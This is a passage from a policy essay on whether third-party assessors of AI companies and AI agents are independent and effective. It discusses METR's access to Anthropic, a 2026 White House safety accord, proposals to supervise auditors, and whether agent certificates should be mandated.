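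In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the independence rules that the law sets for accountants.

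The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but a bank can't remove its examiner, whereas Anthropic admitted METR by choice. But the flat no goes too far. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report openly criticised the company's evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. An evaluator with no power to block a release can still warn people, as long as the company keeps giving it access.

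Deep access also creates dependence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that needs the company's offices, equipment and internal tools depends on it operationally, even if it takes no money. In its 2025 evaluations, METR took no payment from AI companies but accepted free model access and computing credits. The credits are worth a lot to a nonprofit. If each trial of a complex agent used $5 of computing, 30,000 trials would cost $150,000, not including the cost of reviewing the results.

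Access to the model may not be enough either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said at a conference in October that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. She added that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that assessing a complete agent is still expensive. The laboratory testing the refund agent could assess the complete agent, but it would probably never see the model's weights.

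### The White House accord

The biggest AI companies have now promised to have outsiders assess their controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

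The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could give a team like METR's months of access, while the other could hire the consultants who designed its controls to review a small part of their own work.

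Desai runs Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, so stricter qualifications could bring her firm business and keep out newcomers. Her objection is still correct, and it also applies to AIUC-1's auditors, including her own firm, because vendors choose and pay them. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to have their quality independently reviewed. A shop could sensibly ask Schellman for both.

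The deadlines make a weak assessment more likely. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. A board could therefore hold its review before the auditor has found anything. The accord also keeps the payment model with the worst record, in which each company hires its own auditor.

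None of this covers the refund agent, since the accord deals with the companies that build the most capable models. The accord may still influence ordinary certificates, because a laboratory that wins this work could use the same methods and contracts for smaller customers.

### Who would check the assessors

Proposals to fill the gap differ mainly in whether they check assessors before or after the assessors start work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends both. An accreditation programme would grant tiered certifications, with endorsements for particular specialities. A separate nonprofit, an "auditor of auditors", would supervise the accredited firms and could take away their accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

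The model for that body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and a levy on the listed companies pays for most of its work. But these companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so copying the board would add supervision without removing the auditors' conflict of interest. The paper therefore also calls for urgent work on other payment models, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

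Employees of AIUC and of three groups that evaluate AI models (METR, Apollo Research and Transluce) helped write the paper as individuals. Their organisations would gain work if auditing spread, but would also have to answer to the supervisor. These contributors know the practical problems better than most people, but others should help write the rules.

Accreditation alone has a poor record. Anderson doubted that Common Criteria laboratories had much reason to fear losing their licences. A supervisor that secretly repeated some tests would make the threat of losing a licence more believable. If it rechecked one certificate in ten, chosen at random, a laboratory that had issued 20 undeserved passes would have an 88% chance of at least one being rechecked. The recheck would also have to find the fault, and breaches of a spending limit are much easier to find than doubtful refunds.

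The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes several other designs. Some proposals would create a market of "independent verification organisations" that certify models against specific claims or requirements, which resembles the Common Criteria with its many laboratories. Others would set up a single independent or semi-independent tester. Applicants could then no longer shop for a lenient laboratory, but they would have no alternative if the tester was slow or wrong. A third group would have a government body approve AI systems before release. That body would have the authority that METR lacks, but it would also face the staffing problems of the Orange Book.

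Representatives Obernolte and Trahan sponsored the bipartisan draft Great American AI Act, which appeared in the same week of June 2026 as OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The draft defines "affiliates", a definition that any rule on independent assessors would need. Two companies are affiliates if, through an intermediary, one controls the other or the same party controls both. Without such a definition, a developer could own its assessor through a holding company and call it independent.

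An ownership test is easy to apply but misses most of the conflicts of interest in this field, such as a laboratory that gets half its income from one vendor or an evaluator whose friends work at the company being evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover more of these cases by making auditors disclose their financial relationships, though friendships would need a separate rule. A federal law may also be a long way off. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and the president as opposed to legislation.

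### Should anyone have to buy a certificate?

Both older certification markets depended on government purchasing rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar rules for AI, with the strictest audit requirements for systems in areas such as health and defence.

The same rules favored the laboratory that would pass a product most cheaply, because an agency that needed a certificate number gained nothing from a more demanding one. Private buyers can create the same incentive. Many companies ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's examination of a supplier's security controls. Zeltser warns that auditors' promises of a "fast and easy" SOC 2 have threatened the credibility of those reports. According to Desai, AIUC and the professional body behind SOC 2 now offer SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, so auditors could soon make the same promise to vendors of AI agents.

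A mandate can also fail because its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools and appears to have changed employers' behaviour very little. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's own judgement, so an employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its managers make the real choice. A rule that applied only to agents above a certain autonomy level could be avoided in the same way. The vendor could claim a lower level by adding an approval button, which the shop's employee would then have to click 700 times a day.

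Basing the requirement on the harm class would be safer. A refund agent with a hard daily cap could need no certificate, or only a cheap one covering its payment tool, while a pharmacy's agent would need the full evaluation. That would also spare many small vendors the cost that Desai fears would shut them out. Vendors would then have a reason to understate the harm, as some medical device makers do, but a laboratory can test a spending cap far more easily than it can check whether an approver is paying attention.

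The rule should also specify what the certificate must contain, so that even the cheapest one is worth something. For the pharmacy's agent, it could require tests with hostile input, a count of every failed attempt and a laboratory that the vendor didn't choose. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harms of AI requires "robust legal liability" as well as regulation. Liability would help because a vendor that had to repay the pharmacy's losses would have more reason to want an honest test result.

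If a government required certificates before enough laboratories could do the work, vendors would either join a queue or go to whichever laboratory had time for them. The government could instead start with the few uses where a failure could injure someone and extend the rule as capacity grew. Anthropic has promised a related proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. Because these evaluators assess Anthropic itself, governments should also get independent advice on the proposal.
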